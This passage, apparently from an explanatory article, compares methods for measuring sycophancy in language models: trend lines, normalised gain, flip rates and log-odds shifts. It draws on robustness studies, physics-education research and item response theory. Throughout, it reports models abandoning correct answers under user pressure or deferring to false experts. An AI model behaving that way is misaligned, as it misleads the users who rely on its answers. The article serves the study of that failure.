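Their data make a stronger case for the method than this example does. They evaluated 204 classifiers in 213 test conditions and fitted their lines to 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with no special effort to make them robust. On four new sets of images, the line accounted for between 83% and nearly 100% of the variation in accuracy (R²). When models follow a line that closely, a model's raw drop is almost entirely predictable from its baseline, and a ranking by raw drops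 mostly repeats the ranking by baseline. Anything else we can learn about a model has to come from how far it departs from the line. The method also needs no theory of ceilings. If strong models tend to lose fewer points because their scores are compressed, the line fitted to the reference models will already include that effect.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models and included satellite and wildlife images. R² exceeded 0.97 for eight of the ten pairs of datasets in their summary. Training a model for longer, or on more images of the same kind, moved it along the line.

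They also found exceptions. Among models that were 95% accurate at recognising tumours in tissue slides, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On small photographs with added random noise, the trend had an R² of only 0.44. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the trend on a test set of images that the classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on this set, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models.

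Miller and colleagues' mathematical explanation for the straight lines assumes that the shift is independent of the models under test. They show that the relation can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. A user who argues for a wrong answer doesn't usually tailor the argument to one model, but is still closer to an adversary than a new camera is. Some sycophancy tests do tailor the pressure to each model. For example, De Marez and colleagues' main comparison scores each model under whichever of 13 manipulations lowers its performance most. So scores under social pressure may not follow a line, even though image scores do.

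A model can also rise further above the line by getting worse. Classifiers trained to resist deliberately distorted images scored on average 6.7 points above the line on a test that used neighbouring video frames. But Taori and colleagues found that they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than ordinary classifiers of the same design. Their baseline accuracy had also fallen, so the line predicted a lower score for them. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for an improvement in the final score as well. A chatbot whose training damaged its baseline answers could look steadier for the same reason.

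### Which models should define the line?

How far a model sits above the trend line depends on the reference models and on the test used as the baseline. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on captioned photographs from the web. The web-trained models generally came out above the others when ImageNet was the baseline test, but the ranking reversed when the baseline was held-out web photographs. A model does relatively badly on a baseline test that doesn't match its training data, so the trend line predicts a lower score for it on the shifted test, which makes the model look robust.

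Shi and colleagues addressed the problem by predicting the shifted score from both baselines at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. For models trained on LAION, one of the web collections, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. This method requires knowing every model's training data, which the developers of leading chatbots rarely disclose.

Training data matter for language models too. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined over 6,000 saved versions of models. It compared their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on general writing and on test questions. The relationship between the two losses followed smooth curves. Changing the training text moved a model to a different curve, while changing its size or architecture had little effect. The study tested models on new material without any pushback from users,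 but it suggests that models with different training data may need different reference trends.

Later training can also matter. De Marez and colleagues found that larger chat-trained models gave up right answers less often than smaller ones, while the rate hardly changed with size among base models, so a single trend line through both kinds could describe neither. Size, stage of training and model family together explained only about 59% of the variation in the models' worst-case flip rates (95% interval 39% to 78%). A model's position relative to the trend line can also change during training. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that image models pretrained on large datasets rose above the line partway through further training, then lost some or all of that advantage by the end, although their accuracy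 on both tests kept improving.

### Do pressured language models follow a line?

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tests 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with an added sentence in which a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, endorses a wrong option. It reports both accuracies for every model but doesn't fit a line to them. A least-squares fit in log-odds gives a slope of 1.66, an intercept of −1.63 and an R² of 0.82. Accuracy under pressure therefore follows baseline accuracy, but much more loosely than in most of the image tests.

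| Model | Baseline | Expected under pressure | Observed | Raw change | Height above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 48.7% | 18.4% | −53.7 | −30.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.1% | 35.6% | 61.1% | −4.0 | +25.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 61.6% | 76.0% | −2.0 | +14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 87.1% | 83.3% | −6.1 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.5% | +0.3 | +0.3 |

By raw change GPT-5 is the steadiest of the 22 models. By height above the line it is exactly ordinary, and GPT-4o-mini comes first.

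A loose fit doesn't in itself count against the method. The models typically sit about 0.6 from the line in log-odds. With 1,302 questions, the random choice of questions would produce only about a tenth of that for a model near 50%, so most of the scatter must come from real differences between models. These may be differences in susceptibility, or in how firmly models with equal accuracy hold their answers. In the image tests, the tight fit was bad news because it meant that hardly any classifier was more robust than its accuracy implied.

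The loose fit makes it hard to call any single model unusual. For a new model with a baseline of 75%, the 95% prediction interval runs from 25% to 81%. A model that ignored the false expert completely would stay at 75%, which is still inside the interval.

The line also can't be extended to models stronger than GPT-5. It meets the line of no change at about GPT-5's baseline of 92%, and beyond that point it predicts that a false claim will *raise* accuracy. The ceiling also affects the final subtraction, because that is done in percentage points. GPT-4.1 is 0.68 above the line in log-odds, which equals 14 points at its baseline. The same gap in log-odds would be less than 4 points for GPT-5.

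The most serious problem, though, is that the PARROT models include no group left untrained against sycophancy. Taori and colleagues had 78 classifiers that nobody had tried to make robust, so a model above the line had something the others lacked. Newer PARROT models tend to have higher baselines, and their developers have probably also done more to train sycophancy out of them. Celebi and colleagues read the results as evidence of progress in such training, though they say their data can't establish the cause. If they are right, part of the line's steep slope comes from that training, and GPT-5 scores zero because the line already reflects the training that models with its baseline tend to have had. Adjusting for baseline would then subtract some of the disposition that the evaluator set out to measure.

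*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports a tighter relation, but it addresses a different question. Across 207 combinations of an open model and a misleading cue (or none), the rate of caving closely follows the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the suggested one. The study measures that gap after the cue, so the gap already includes the effect of the pressure, and the caving rate comes from the same probabilities. For five other models, run through an online service, the pooled correlation was −0.58, weaker than the study's preset criterion of −0.8, although each of those results rested on very few caved answers.

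Even the direction of the trend depends on the test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models' safety scores with a general ability score built from twelve benchmarks. On a test of how often a model repeats the user's preferred answer, the correlation between ability and resistance was −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. In PARROT, the more capable models were steadier. The two studies used different tests and different generations of models, so both results may be right, but using the trend line from one to judge models in the other would give badly wrong results.

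The trend within a model can also run opposite to the trend across models. In PARROT, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which had the lowest baseline, switched to the false expert's option on 92% of the questions it had initially answered correctly, while GPT-5 did so on 0.6%. But *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* compared six languages within each model and found that right answers were generally less stable in the languages where the model was more accurate. For Llama, the correlation between accuracy and flips was above 0.8 on both sets of questions. There were only six languages and the correlations barely reach significance, but they are still a reason not to use a slope measured within one model to compare different models.

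Some results can't go on the plot. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), an appeal to authority reduced three small models to 0.0% accuracy, and the log-odds of zero are undefined. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), direct social pressure barely moved most models, so there was little change to fit a line to. But further questioning caused large reversals, including in some models with high baseline accuracy.

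Each kind of pressure would need its own trend line, because Huang and Zhang's rankings of models under stated opinions and bare challenges barely agreed. The degree of agreement also changed when they restricted the form of the reply. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the part of a language model's score on each shifted test that its ordinary performance predicts, then checks whether the remainders on different tests agree. Applying this method to pressure would show whether a model that sits above the line for one kind of objection also sits above it for others. If it doesn't, its position above the line reflects its reaction to a particular form of words rather than general steadiness.

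Many evaluations include about ten models, which is too few to estimate the trend line precisely. With ten models and the same scatter and spread of baselines as in PARROT, the estimate of the expected score at a 90% baseline could be anywhere between 77% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could then fall well above or well below the line, depending on which ten models the evaluator tested.

Models with similar baselines can be compared without a trend line. PARROT reports baselines of 78%, 79% and 81% for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, and scores under pressure of 76%, 68% and 50%. The small differences in baseline can't explain gaps that large. But GPT-5 starts more than ten points above all three, so comparing it with them still requires an assumption about how the scale behaves near its top.

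## Dividing the change by the room left, and counting only answers that were right at first

A trend line needs many reference models, but an evaluator can divide a model's change by its headroom using only that model's two scores. Physics education researchers have used this method since 1998 under the name *normalised gain*. For a score that rises, the formula is:

normalised gain = (later score − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

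Suppose a prompt that asks for more careful answers raises one model from 90% to 95% and another from 50% to 70%.

| Measure | 90% to 95% | 50% to 70% | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change | 5 points | 20 points | second model |
| Change divided by headroom | 0.50 | 0.40 | first model |
| Shift in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.85 | second model |

The first model eliminated half of its errors and the second eliminated two fifths, so dividing by headroom puts the first ahead. Log-odds also reflect the growth in right answers, which was 40% for the second model and less than 6% for the first. That difference is large enough to put the second ahead again.

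The three measures depend on different assumptions about how the prompt affects answers. If the prompt corrects a fixed share of a model's errors and doesn't change its right answers, equally responsive models will have equal normalised gains.

The result also depends on the direction of the change. If the models instead fell from 95% to 90% and from 70% to 50%, their headroom would be their starting distance from zero. The ratios would be 0.05 and 0.29, so by this measure the second model would now have changed far more. The shifts in log-odds would be the same size as before.

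### The case from physics teaching

*Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) reports results from 62 introductory physics courses, whose 6,542 students took a multiple-choice mechanics test at the start and end. Courses with higher starting scores tended to have smaller raw gains (correlation −0.49) and higher final scores (+0.55). Normalised gain had almost no correlation with the starting score (+0.02), although courses' average starting scores ranged from 18% to 71%.

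Normalised gain also differed clearly between teaching methods. The 14 traditional courses, taught mainly through lectures, had an average normalised gain of 0.23, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. The 48 courses that relied on discussion and hands-on activities averaged 0.48. Hake concluded that normalised gain was a reasonable rough measure of a course's effectiveness for students with very different preparation.

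This is good evidence, but only for the range of scores in the survey. No course started above 71%, while many AI models start above 90%, where the ratio is much less reliable.

### Does normalised gain favour high starters?

Later studies of physics courses differed on whether the correlation between starting score and normalised gain was near zero. Coletta and Phillips found a correlation of 0.63 in 38 classes. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016), which combined published results for about 50,000 students, found no correlation after correcting for the test and the teaching method.

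The main critique of normalised gain came from Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains on concept inventories*. They used data on 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. Normalised gain had a correlation of 0.43 with the average starting score, while Cohen's d, which divides the average change by the standard deviation of the scores, had a correlation of −0.11. They also compared men and women in 43 courses. Men had started higher in 41 of them. Men benefited more in 33 courses when measured by normalised gain, and in 22 when measured by Cohen's d. Nissen and colleagues concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start high.

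Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, replied that the critique had left out reasoning ability. Students who reason well tend to start higher and also learn more from the same teaching, so their larger normalised gains can be real. Coletta and Steinert advised researchers to consider a separate measure of ability, such as a test of scientific reasoning, when they interpret the gains. Hake had reported a similar result in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, where students' normalised gains in one course had a correlation of 0.32 with their scores on an earlier mathematics test.

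A correlation with the starting score therefore doesn't prove bias. If able students really learn a larger share of what they didn't know, a fair measure should show it. But the correlation could also come from the scale. Suppose teaching raises every student's log-odds by exactly 1. Normalised gain then rises with the starting score, from 0.26 for a student who starts at 20% to 0.46 for one who starts at 50% and 0.61 for one who starts at 90%.

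Other conditions produce the opposite bias. In *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019), final scores did not depend on starting scores, so dividing by the room left introduced a dependence on them. If everyone finishes at 70%, a student who started at 50% has a normalised gain of 0.40 and one who started at 60% has a gain of 0.25.

Random error in the first test also makes high scorers appear to improve less. A student who guesses well on that test seems to have less left to learn, and then seems to learn a smaller share of it. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) points out that this error always adds a negative component to the correlation between first score and share learned, so a correlation near zero, like Hake's, could hide a positive one.

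Switching to Cohen's d doesn't solve the problem. Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, followed 4,409 students who took the same mechanics course at one university over nine years. Spring students arrived better prepared than autumn students, and both normalised gain and Cohen's d were higher in spring. They recommend plotting final scores against starting scores, then using the curve to predict how a class with a given level of preparation would score. This resembles the trend-line method for AI models, except that the curve comes from students within one course.

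Given this dispute, normalised gain can't be assumed to be fair in general. It is fair when change is proportional to headroom, and researchers have to check that for each kind of teaching or prompt. Evaluators of AI models also face the missing-variable problem, since a model with a high baseline may really be more responsive to a helpful prompt.

### Why the ratio breaks down near the ceiling

An improvement of one percentage point is a normalised gain of 0.02 at a baseline of 50%, 0.20 at 95% and 1.00 at 99%. A few lucky answers can therefore largely determine the result for a strong model.

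Losses cause a further problem. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, cite the criticism that the measure implicitly assumes nobody loses a right answer, although such losses are fairly common. Let p be the baseline, c the share of wrong answers that become right, and r the share of right answers that become wrong. The raw change is c(1 − p) − rp, and dividing it by the headroom, 1 − p, gives:

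normalised gain = c − r × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a prompt makes every model correct 40% of its wrong answers and lose 2% of its right ones.

| Baseline | Raw change | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +19.0 points | 0.38 |
| 90% | +2.2 points | 0.22 |
| 95% | +0.1 points | 0.02 |
| 99% | −1.6 points | −1.58 |

The models respond identically, but their normalised gains range from 0.38 to −1.58 because the formula multiplies the loss rate by the odds of a right answer at baseline. Those odds are 1 when baseline accuracy is 50% and 99 when it is 99%.

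Individual students can have even more extreme results. Nissen and colleagues note that a student's normalised gain can never exceed 1 but can fall to about −32, if the student starts with 32 right answers out of 33 and finishes with none.

Such values make averages unreliable. Suppose a model rises from 50% to 70% on one topic and falls from 98% to 94% on another. Its normalised gains are 0.40 and −2.00, for an average of −0.80. But its average score rises from 74% to 82%, a normalised gain of 0.31. Hake's definition uses the average scores. McKagan and colleagues report that many researchers average the individual gains instead, and that most studies don't state which calculation they used.

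The physicists Marx and Cummings proposed *normalised change* to deal with the negative values. It divides a gain by the distance to the top and a loss by the distance to the bottom, so the result always lies between −1 and 1. The slip from 98% to 94% becomes −0.04. But this creates a new bias near the ceiling. For a model at 98%, a rise of one point scores 0.50 and a fall of one point scores −0.01. If the second score is equally likely to be a point higher or a point lower by chance, the average normalised change is about 0.24, and the model appears to improve.

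Researchers have disputed whether normalised gains have a meaningful average. Burkholder and colleagues argued that gains across physics courses roughly follow a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that the mean and standard deviation don't exist. Coletta (2023) disagreed in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*. Courses that start well below the ceiling are unlikely to produce extreme ratios, so even if Coletta is right about physics courses, the finding wouldn't extend to AI models that start at 99%.

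### The usual flip rate is a division by headroom

In most sycophancy tests the user argues for a wrong answer, which pushes accuracy down, so the headroom is the whole baseline score. The usual flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under pressure. If no wrong answers become right, this equals the raw drop in accuracy divided by the headroom.

Model H fell from 80% to 70%, which would give a flip rate of 12.5%. Model L fell from 60% to 50%, which would give a flip rate of 16.7%. L looks easier to sway by this measure, although H moved more in log-odds.

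This flip rate does very little to correct for ceiling effects. Models A, B and C from the opening example show why (the push is measured in log-odds).

| Model | Push | Raw drop | Drop divided by headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 points | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 46 points | 0.63 |
| C | 3 | 25 points | 0.26 |

Dividing each model's drop by its headroom, the distance from its starting score to the bottom of the scale, leaves the misleading ranking by raw drop unchanged. Models A and C start at 98%, so dividing their drops by 0.98 hardly changes them. Compression at the top of the scale, where both models start, hides their movement, and dividing by the distance to the bottom doesn't correct for it.

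In most models, pressure seems unlikely to overturn firmly and weakly held right answers at the same rate, so the flip rate may not be a fair measure of susceptibility. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, an opposing opinion moved verdicts much more when the model had been divided at baseline. The flip rate also counts some answers that were right only by luck and would have changed without pressure.

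### Each model is scored on different questions

If the evaluator discards the questions each model first got wrong, a model that gets 60% right and a model that gets 90% right are tested on different questions. The weaker model is tested mostly on easy questions, while the stronger one is also tested on harder questions, where an objection may be more persuasive. The filter therefore tends to make weaker models look more resistant to pressure than they are.

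*Talked Out of the Truth*, a study of models that reason about images, shows how much this can matter. At baseline, the five models each answered between 46% and 67% of its 462 questions correctly. There were only 127 questions that all five answered correctly, and the matched comparison dropped one because it was the only question about reading clocks. The table compares how often each model's reasoning gave way when the user asserted a wrong answer in the same message as the question. The own-set rates for GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are sums of the study's failure categories.

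| Model | Questions right at baseline | Sycophancy on its own set | Sycophancy on the shared 126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 214 | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 251 | 44.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 285 | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 300 | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 308 | 17.9% | 6.0% |

The ranking didn't change. When the user objected in a second message instead, GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.90), and rates fell by up to 22.5 points.

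The gaps between models changed much more than their order. GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude were practically tied when each was scored on the questions it had first answered correctly, but they were 10 points apart on the shared questions. Mistral's rate fell least, by 7 points, which makes sense because the shared set contains more than half of the questions it had got right. Scoring each model on its own correct answers had made the weakest model look closer to the others than it was on the shared questions.

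*Talked Out of the Truth* attributes the lower rates to easier questions, but the mix of subjects changed too. Half of the shared questions test for racial stereotypes, compared with about 29% to 37% of each model's own set. Models gave way least often on the stereotype questions, at 16% on average, and most often on pathology images, at 64%, so some of the fall must come from the change in mix. Averaging the rates by subject with fixed weights would remove that part.

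A shared set also shrinks as the evaluator adds models. The weakest model limits the set most, and a very weak one could leave only trivial questions. Comparing models two at a time keeps more questions, but each pair then has its own set.

### Four flip rates instead of one

Leaving out the questions a model first got wrong removes information about whether it accepts good corrections. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, reported results separately for questions the model first got right and those it got wrong. They asked 14 open models roughly 42,600 factual questions, first alone and then with a right or wrong opinion from the user, phrased in 21 ways. The four resulting flip rates shown here are averages over the models and nine topics.

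| Rate | Answer at baseline | User's opinion | What counts as a flip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | right | wrong | right to wrong | 19.5% |
| Regression | right | right | right to wrong | 4.5% |
| Correction | wrong | right | wrong to right | 52.8% |
| Self-correction | wrong | wrong | wrong to right | 9.6% |

Each rate is calculated only over the questions with the baseline answer shown in its row. Reporting the two rates separately removes one artifact of raw change. Suppose two models both have the average sycophancy and self-correction rates, but one starts at 90% accuracy and the other at 50%. Under wrong opinions, the first loses 16.6 points of accuracy and the second only 5.0, because the first has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

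The regression rate is a useful comparison because a model that abandons the right answer when the user endorses it can't be deferring to the user. It may be reacting to the changed wording of the prompt, or the automatic scoring may have misread its reply. The average regression rate of 4.5% suggests that some of the 19.5% in the first row isn't deference either, though such changes may not be equally common when the user's opinion is wrong.

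Sycophancy and regression rates correlated at only 0.51 across models, so one can't replace the other. Larger models had lower rates of both, but self-correction rates showed no consistent trend with size. Seo and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at recovering from their own errors.

The second half of that conclusion is less certain, because the rate is again based on different questions for each model. A larger model's remaining errors are probably on harder questions. If it and a small model had made the same mistakes, the larger model might recover more often. Seo and colleagues handled a similar problem in comparing topics by checking that the pattern held within each level of difficulty. Comparing models within those levels would be a better test of recovery.

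### How accuracy limits the number of flips

Even when an evaluator counts every change of answer, a model's accuracy can limit how many changes are possible. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) works out this limit for a different disturbance, the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. The study tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. It asked each question with K options K times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. A question counts as a flip if the model chooses options with different content in different rotations.

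Let A be the model's accuracy over all the rotations. With N questions there are NK answers, of which NK(1 − A) are wrong. Only one option is right, so a question that flips must have at least one wrong answer. The number of flips can't exceed the number of wrong answers, which gives a cap:

flip rate ≤ min(1, K(1 − A))

With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. At 75% accuracy or below, this limit reaches 100% and has no effect.

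More accurate models flipped less. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95. To find out how much of this correlation the cap alone could produce, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by its cap, then shuffled the scaled rates among combinations with the same number of options, while keeping each combination's own cap. Any correlation that remains after the shuffling comes from the cap.

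| Combinations tested | Actual correlation | Typical correlation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, cap below 1 | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Four options, cap below 1 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Cap equal to 1, any number of options | −0.88 | −0.05 |

In the first two rows, the cap alone can explain a very strong correlation. An evaluator who had tested only accurate models could easily have mistaken that correlation for evidence that better models are steadier. The cap can't be the whole explanation, because in the third row accurate models still flipped less where the cap imposed no limit.

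Models also flipped more often on questions where their two leading options had similar probabilities. In a typical combination, when a question that flipped was paired with one that didn't, the flipped question had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. The pattern was weaker but still present among questions the model got wrong in every rotation. How firmly a model prefers its answer is therefore a likely source of the remaining correlation.

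The −0.88 doesn't show that accurate models resist social pressure from users better, because nobody argues for an answer when the options are reordered. The cap also doesn't apply in the same form to sycophancy tests. It uses accuracy averaged over all the rotations, while a sycophancy test normally compares flips with baseline accuracy alone, so a model with a 95% baseline could still lose every right answer under pressure.

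A similar limit applies to corrections. If a user suggests right answers, a model with a 95% baseline can change at most 5% of its answers from wrong to right, while one with a 50% baseline can change up to half. An evaluator who counts corrections as a share of all questions will tend to find that more accurate models accept fewer of them. Shuffling the scaled rates in the same way would show whether those models are more resistant to correction or just have fewer mistakes to correct.

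## Measuring the shift in log-odds

Ok and colleagues found that answers flip mostly on questions where a model's two leading options have similar probabilities. In the fourth way to compare models, an evaluator measures the gap between these two options in log-odds before and after pressure, then ranks the models by how far it moved. The method assumes that each answer reflects an underlying preference with no upper or lower limit, and that pressure acts on this preference.

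### When a push changes an answer

The way language models choose their words gives this assumption some support. Before each word or letter, the network computes a score for every candidate, called a *logit*, which can be any number. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. For answers a and b with logits z(a) and z(b), the total cancels when we subtract one log-probability from the other:

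log P(a) − log P(b) = z(a) − z(b)

Firmness is this difference at baseline, where a is the model's own answer and b is the one the user suggests. Under pressure it shrinks by the size of the push:

preference under pressure = firmness − push

If there are only two options and the model always gives the more probable one, it changes its answer exactly when push exceeds firmness. De Marez and colleagues built their study on this rule. With more options, the model can also switch to a third answer, so push exceeding firmness means only that the suggested answer has become more probable than the original one.

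Suppose models D and E each answer 100 two-option questions correctly at baseline, with these levels of firmness:

| Firmness | Questions for D | Questions for E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 to 4 | 20 | 20 |
| above 4 | 20 | 60 |

An objection with a push of 2 on every question flips 40% of D's answers and 10% of E's, although it moves both models equally. A push of 1 gives flip rates of 20% and 5%, and a push of 3 gives 60% and 20%, so a stronger objection would seem to reveal a larger difference between the models. Flip rates can also be equal when the models move by different amounts. If the same objection had a push of 1 on D and 3 on E, both would flip on 20% of questions.

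Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, measure the same quantity and call it "belief push". They write two versions of each question, one with the user's opinion and one without it, and take the difference in log-odds between them. A model that would have agreed with the user anyway gets a push of zero, so ordinary agreement doesn't count as sycophancy.

Log-odds also make it easier to remove a model's preference for a particular letter. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, had a 93% bias toward option A, so they showed every question with the options in both orders. Suppose a model's firmness is 1 and its preference for the letter A adds 2 to the log-odds of option A. Its measured firmness is then 3 when its answer is option A and −1 when it is option B, and the average is the correct value,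 1. Averaging the two probabilities instead (95.3% and 26.9%) gives 61.1%, or log-odds of only 0.45. Pressure can also change the letter preference, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports the shift toward the letter A separately from the shift that remains once the letter preference cancels out.

### Do influences add up in log-odds?

A model's logits are unbounded whatever the model does, so their existence doesn't show that pressure moves them by a constant amount. The best evidence that influences add up on this scale comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath, and tried to change its answers in two ways. One was to put up to 128 examples of the desired answers in the prompt. The other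 was *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal state. Their model of the result is a sum:

log-odds = a × steering strength + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's probabilities at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five sets of statements.

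The sum also explains why examples can seem to have little effect at first and then change the answers suddenly. If a model has a 0.1% chance of giving the desired answer, a shift of 3 in log-odds raises that chance to 2%. A second shift of 3 raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%.

This supports using log-odds, within limits. The equation fits averages over many questions better than individual answers, and it fails when the steering is very strong. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which steering worked very unevenly across prompts and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. A constant average shift can therefore hide large differences between questions. A user's objection also differs from examples and steering, so additivity needs to be tested separately for objections.

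### Item response theory

Psychologists have long used a similar model for people who take tests. *Item response theory* places people and questions on a single scale, so that the chance of a right answer depends on how far a person's ability exceeds a question's difficulty. The Personality Project's *The "New Psychometrics"*, a textbook chapter, credits the approach to Georg Rasch and to Frederic Lord, the author of Lord's paradox. In a common version:

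log-odds of a right answer = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Discrimination is how sharply a question separates people whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes applying the theory to AI systems, including "suggestibility" items that test whether a model gives up a right answer under social pressure. When a question has two options, the right-hand side of the equation is the model's firmness on that question, and an objection works like an increase in difficulty.

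The theory explains why a raw score can show a difference between models that doesn't exist in their preferences. Suppose a weak model has an ability of 1, a strong model has an ability of 3, discrimination is 1 throughout, and an objection lowers both models' log-odds by exactly 1.

| Test | Difficulty | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 88.1% to 73.1% (−15.0) | 98.2% to 95.3% (−2.9) |
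| Medium | 1.5 | 37.8% to 18.2% (−19.5) | 81.8% to 62.2% (−19.5) |
| Hard | 3 | 11.9% to 4.7% (−7.2) | 50.0% to 26.9% (−23.1) |

On the easy test, the weak model loses about five times as many points as the strong one. On the hard test, the strong model loses three times as many as the weak one. Statisticians call this difference in losses an *interaction*, because the effect of the pressure seems to depend on the model. This one appears only in the percentages, and the choice of questions determines which model loses more.

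Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, established this for psychological experiments by using an item response model to derive the total scores researchers should expect under different conditions. The total scores often showed interactions when there were none on the underlying trait, and the size and direction of these false interactions depended on the test's difficulty. Real interactions also looked smaller in the total scores than they were. So a ceiling can hide a difference between models as well as create one. Morse and Johanson found that, under some conditions, raw scores also produce too many false interactions when each question has several possible scores instead of two. Rescaling the scores with a suitable item response model reduces the problem. This is relevant to sycophancy tests that give half marks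 for partial agreement.

### How often does a straight-line analysis find a false interaction?

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, measured how often researchers would be fooled. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended on two variables, x and z, with no interaction in log-odds:

log-odds of yes = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z

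In an AI evaluation, x could be the model and z the pressure. For each condition, 10,000 datasets of 250 to 1,000 observations were generated and analysed with both ordinary linear regression, which treats the outcome as a percentage that rises in a straight line, and logistic regression, which works in log-odds.

When β₀ was 0 (about half the outcomes were "yes"), linear regression found false interactions no more often than it should. When β₀ was 2 (about 88% "yes"), its interaction estimates were far from zero and false interactions were common. Logistic regression found false interactions at the expected rate of 5% in both cases. With β₁ and β₂ equal to 1, linear regression produced too many false interactions at every sample size once the share of "yes" exceeded 75%. In small samples, the excess was smaller when the effects were smaller.

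The false interaction comes from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. This curve is approximately a polynomial, and one of its terms is −β₀β₁β₂xz/8. That term appears as an interaction in a linear regression, although the log-odds contain no product of x and z. It disappears when β₀ is 0, in the middle of the scale.

Larger samples made the errors more frequent, because they give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. An evaluator who tests models near 90% accuracy on thousands of questions is therefore especially likely to find a "highly significant" difference in susceptibility that appears only when the shift is measured in percentages.

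Domingue and colleagues also simulated a floor, where every value below a certain point is recorded as that point. Linear regression again produced false interactions, but a Tobit model, which accounts for the hidden values, did not. They cite a case from research on depression in which trauma appeared to strengthen the effect of genetic risk in a linear analysis. In log-odds, the lines relating genetic risk to depression were parallel for people with and without trauma.

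These simulations can't establish that log-odds are the right scale for language models. Logistic regression did well because Domingue and colleagues generated the data from a logistic curve. When they stretched the upper part of a continuous scale, the false interactions returned, and an analyst who doesn't know the true stretch can't undo it. They warn that scores from item response models may not have equal units either. According to Embretson, rescaling can affect every interaction except a crossover, in which the groups change places. For other interactions, the case for log-odds depends on evidence that the effects of pressure add up on that scale.

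### The log-odds of an average

An evaluator who has only accuracy figures can't recover the push by converting them to log-odds. Suppose a model has a firmness of 4 on half its questions and 0 on the other half, and samples its answers according to their probabilities. Its accuracy is 74.1%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. An objection with a push of 2 on every question lowers its accuracy on the two halves to 88.1% and 11.9%, for an average of 50% and log-odds of 0. That drop of 1.05 is about half of the true push. A model with a firmness of 1.05 on every question would start with the same accuracy, but its log-odds would fall by the full 2.

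Evaluators should therefore calculate the push on each question first, then average. The trend lines for PARROT and the image classifiers used the log-odds of average accuracy. They can still describe how scores move together, but their distances in log-odds do not measure the push.

### A sharper model moves further

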